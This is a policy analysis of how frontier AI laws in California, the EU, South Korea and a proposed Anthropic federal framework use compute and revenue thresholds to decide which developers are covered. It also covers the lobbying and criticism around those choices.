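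In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and split the duties into two tiers, which made the final law lighter on middle-sized developers but slightly heavier on the smallest ones. Under the July amendments, a developer with a model above 10^26 operations would have had all the duties if its revenue was $200 million, and none if it was $50 million. Under the September version, both developers had to publish basic facts about new models and report critical incidents, but neither needed a safety framework.

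### Who lobbied, and for what

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says in its September analysis that legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns", but it does not say who wanted a higher revenue figure. The bill was sponsored by Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, which all favor AI safety rules. Its registered opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and a business software association. None of them is a venture capital firm, and neither a16z nor Y Combinator is on the list. They may have lobbied privately or cared less about a bill that did not threaten to block any model.

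The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter written after the threshold rose to $500 million, they argued that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model, and quoted the California Report's warning against tests based on a company's size. The associations also wanted smaller penalties for paperwork errors, at least 60 days to correct a violation, and less frequent reports on models used inside a company.

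The associations' letter counts against the idea that industry pressure produced the revenue test. The associations say they took the same position on SB 1047, so they did not invent it for this bill. Their argument also has merit, since a small company can train a dangerous model. But they represent many large companies, which would face costs that smaller competitors avoid. Removing the size test would also have given startups a new reason to fight the bill. The letter does not show how much these interests mattered.

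Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including the test, in September 2025. It praised the exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models. In its letter to the legislature, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic expected SB 53 to cover its own work, and said the law would mostly formalize what it and other leading developers already did. A developer in that position gives up little by supporting an exemption for smaller rivals, and the exemption makes the bill easier to pass.

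Most plausibly, Wiener and the committee used the revenue test to build support. Companies influenced the figures, and Anthropic supplied the first one. But legislators had learned about startups' concerns from the fight over SB 1047, and there is clearer evidence that they anticipated those concerns than that startups demanded this particular exemption.

### Mistral and the European resistance of 2023

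European startups also feared being covered. The best known was Mistral, a Paris company that former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta had founded earlier in 2023. Its advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the AI Act should regulate products and uses of AI, not the underlying models. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

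In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper, opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish documents describing their models and would face no penalties at first. This went further than a revenue exemption because it would have removed binding duties from every developer, including the American companies.

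The governments did not get this, but the final Act gave them some relief. It limited the stricter duties to systemic-risk models, let providers show compliance through a code of practice, and exempted most open-source developers from the documentation duties. Its threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was also well above the compute used to train Mistral's models at the time.

The threshold left a lot of room for models such as Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral released in December 2023. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would have needed nearly 130 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations. Meta's Llama 3, a leading model released the following spring, used about 15 trillion.

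The threshold therefore protected Mistral at first without any test of the company's size, which may be why nobody is known to have asked for one. The three governments also had a tactical reason not to ask. They were arguing against any binding EU rules on models, and asking to exempt small companies would have conceded that the rules were suitable for large ones.

This protection did not last long. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, twice the threshold. A revenue test like California's would still have protected the company. Yet when France and Germany sought relief for local developers in 2025, they asked for a higher compute threshold. That would help a European developer even after its sales had grown, but it would also help any American or Chinese competitor whose model took the same amount of compute to train.

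Europe had fewer frontier developers than California, but its negotiators still faced pressure to protect them. A single startup with its government's support could influence the whole negotiation. Industry structure therefore helps explain why European negotiators eased the rules, but not why they used compute instead of revenue to do so.

### Which developers are near each threshold

Estimates of training compute suggest that the two thresholds affect different national industries. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates to count three models above 10^26, all from the American companies OpenAI and xAI. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 come from a more mixed group of developers, including the European company Mistral, which made Mistral Large 2.

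On those figures, raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would free Mistral from the presumption and leave only American models under it. In California, the same threshold applies to companies based in the state or nearby. Legislators there could expect to hear from both the developers they were regulating and startups hoping to compete with those developers. That gave them a reason to add a financial test even though 10^26 was already high.

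The number of small developers above 10^26 operations could grow quickly. If the projection of more than 200 models above that level by 2030 is right, the American compute threshold will become much less effective at exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's December announcement makes that projection less certain. If efficient training becomes standard, fewer models than expected may pass 10^26, and the revenue test would matter less.

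### South Korea's higher threshold

South Korea could protect its developers with a compute threshold alone. It set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which no Korean model is known to have passed, and the ministry said in September 2025 that none had. This threshold is ten times the EU's 10^25, which gives Korean companies about twenty extra months before they reach it if their largest training runs grow fourfold a year.

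An American-style revenue threshold of $500 million would have been much less useful to Korea's leading AI developers. Several of them, including Naver, SK Telecom and LG, are large companies or belong to large business groups, and each has revenue far above that figure. The threshold would have protected smaller Korean startups but not these companies, so a government that wants to help its own industry has good reason to prefer a high compute threshold.

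There is no direct evidence that the ministry chose the threshold to spare Korean developers. Its published explanation cites technical progress and the American standard of 10^26. The motive is plausible given the Act's promotional aims and the government's policy of minimum regulation, but these would also favor a lenient threshold for everyone. By the ministry's own estimate, no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26, so the threshold gave Korean companies no immediate advantage over American ones.

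The Korean case shows that a country can ease the rules for its industry without a financial test. A government whose developers are well behind the frontier can set the compute threshold above what they use. In California, a startup and a technology giant can train models of the same size, so the state could not use a compute threshold alone to exempt its startups without also exempting the leading developers. A revenue test can distinguish between the two.

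### Anthropic's proposal of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic considered the state laws too weak and wanted a lower compute threshold. Anthropic (2026) set out its recommendations in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, which it published in June and wrote mainly for the US federal government. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
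- It earns more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic says the money figures are meant to capture very large developers. The $500 million figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review all the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also expects that dangerous models may take less compute in the future, and that a test of capabilities may then make more sense.

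Anthropic's proposal would require more of covered developers than the state laws do. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security program that covers their models and the computers they train them on. The proposal also describes how an agency could stop the release of unsafe models. These duties are costly enough that the exemption for small companies matters a great deal.

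Anthropic's version has a lower compute figure than California's, counts only revenue from AI, and adds spending as an alternative. The table applies both tests to three invented developers, each with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Developer | California SB 53 | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Startup: $40 million in revenue, all from AI; $150 million a year on AI research | Lighter duties | Not covered |
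| Research laboratory: no revenue; $3 billion a year on AI research | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Retailer: $10 billion in revenue, $100 million of it from AI; $300 million a year on AI research | Lighter and heavier duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposed framework, which is meant to replace California's law, would cover the well-funded laboratory that California mostly exempts. It would exempt the retailer, whose sales are a poor measure of its AI work. It would also leave the startup with no duties, whereas California requires even the smallest frontier developer to report critical incidents.

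Whether any startup could meet the money test depends on the definition of "startup". Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, because developing a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. A young company that spends over $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluator, even though its investors may still consider it a startup.

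### Sacks's objection

In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks wrote on October 17 that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, and he questioned whether 10^25 operations still marked the frontier.

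Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports that Sacks argued well-funded laboratories can absorb the costs of safety rules more easily than small firms and independent developers can. If so, a rule that Anthropic presents as a safeguard could protect it from competition.

This argument is strong against a law whose only threshold is 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler's figures imply that a training run of that size now costs only a few million dollars, which many startups can raise. If a startup had to hire an evaluator and publish regular risk reports, compliance could cost more than training the model.

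The argument is much weaker if the law also has Anthropic's financial threshold. A startup could train a model with ten or twenty times the compute threshold and still have no duties until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research. The fixed costs that concern Sacks would then fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not on their smaller competitors.

Indirect evidence suggests that the leaked draft contains the money test, but this is unconfirmed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translates the June framework into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But he added that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like to see in law, so it may differ from the framework on the money test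 too. 24/7 Wall St. describes the draft as counting any model above 10^25 as a frontier system, but the draft could still include a revenue test elsewhere. California's law also defines a frontier model by compute alone and uses revenue only to define a large developer.

Sacks has a point that the framework could "eventually" cover many more companies, even with its $500 million revenue test. Adjusting that figure for inflation would not keep up with an industry that is growing far faster than prices. As software companies build AI into their products, more of their revenue could count as coming from AI, which the framework's scope provisions do not define. A company that passed $500 million this way would be covered once it also trained a model above 10^25 operations, which is becoming cheap. "Most of Silicon Valley" still seems an exaggeration, since many software companies use other developers'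 models and few startups ever reach $500 million in sales.

Other critics thought the draft asked too little of Anthropic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and puts the company's business interests ahead of safety. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model. The draft would also override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, so any size test it contains would replace theirs. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, as now on the defensive.

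Cimino responded to what he saw as the four main criticisms, which concerned overriding state laws, the power to block models, how much harm counts as catastrophic, and how the rules would be updated. He promised to revise the language on state laws. He did not include the bill's reach over startups among the main criticisms. Anthropic could answer much of Sacks's objection by publishing a revised bill that clearly includes the framework's revenue and spending tests. Sacks would then have to explain which startups he expects to meet them.
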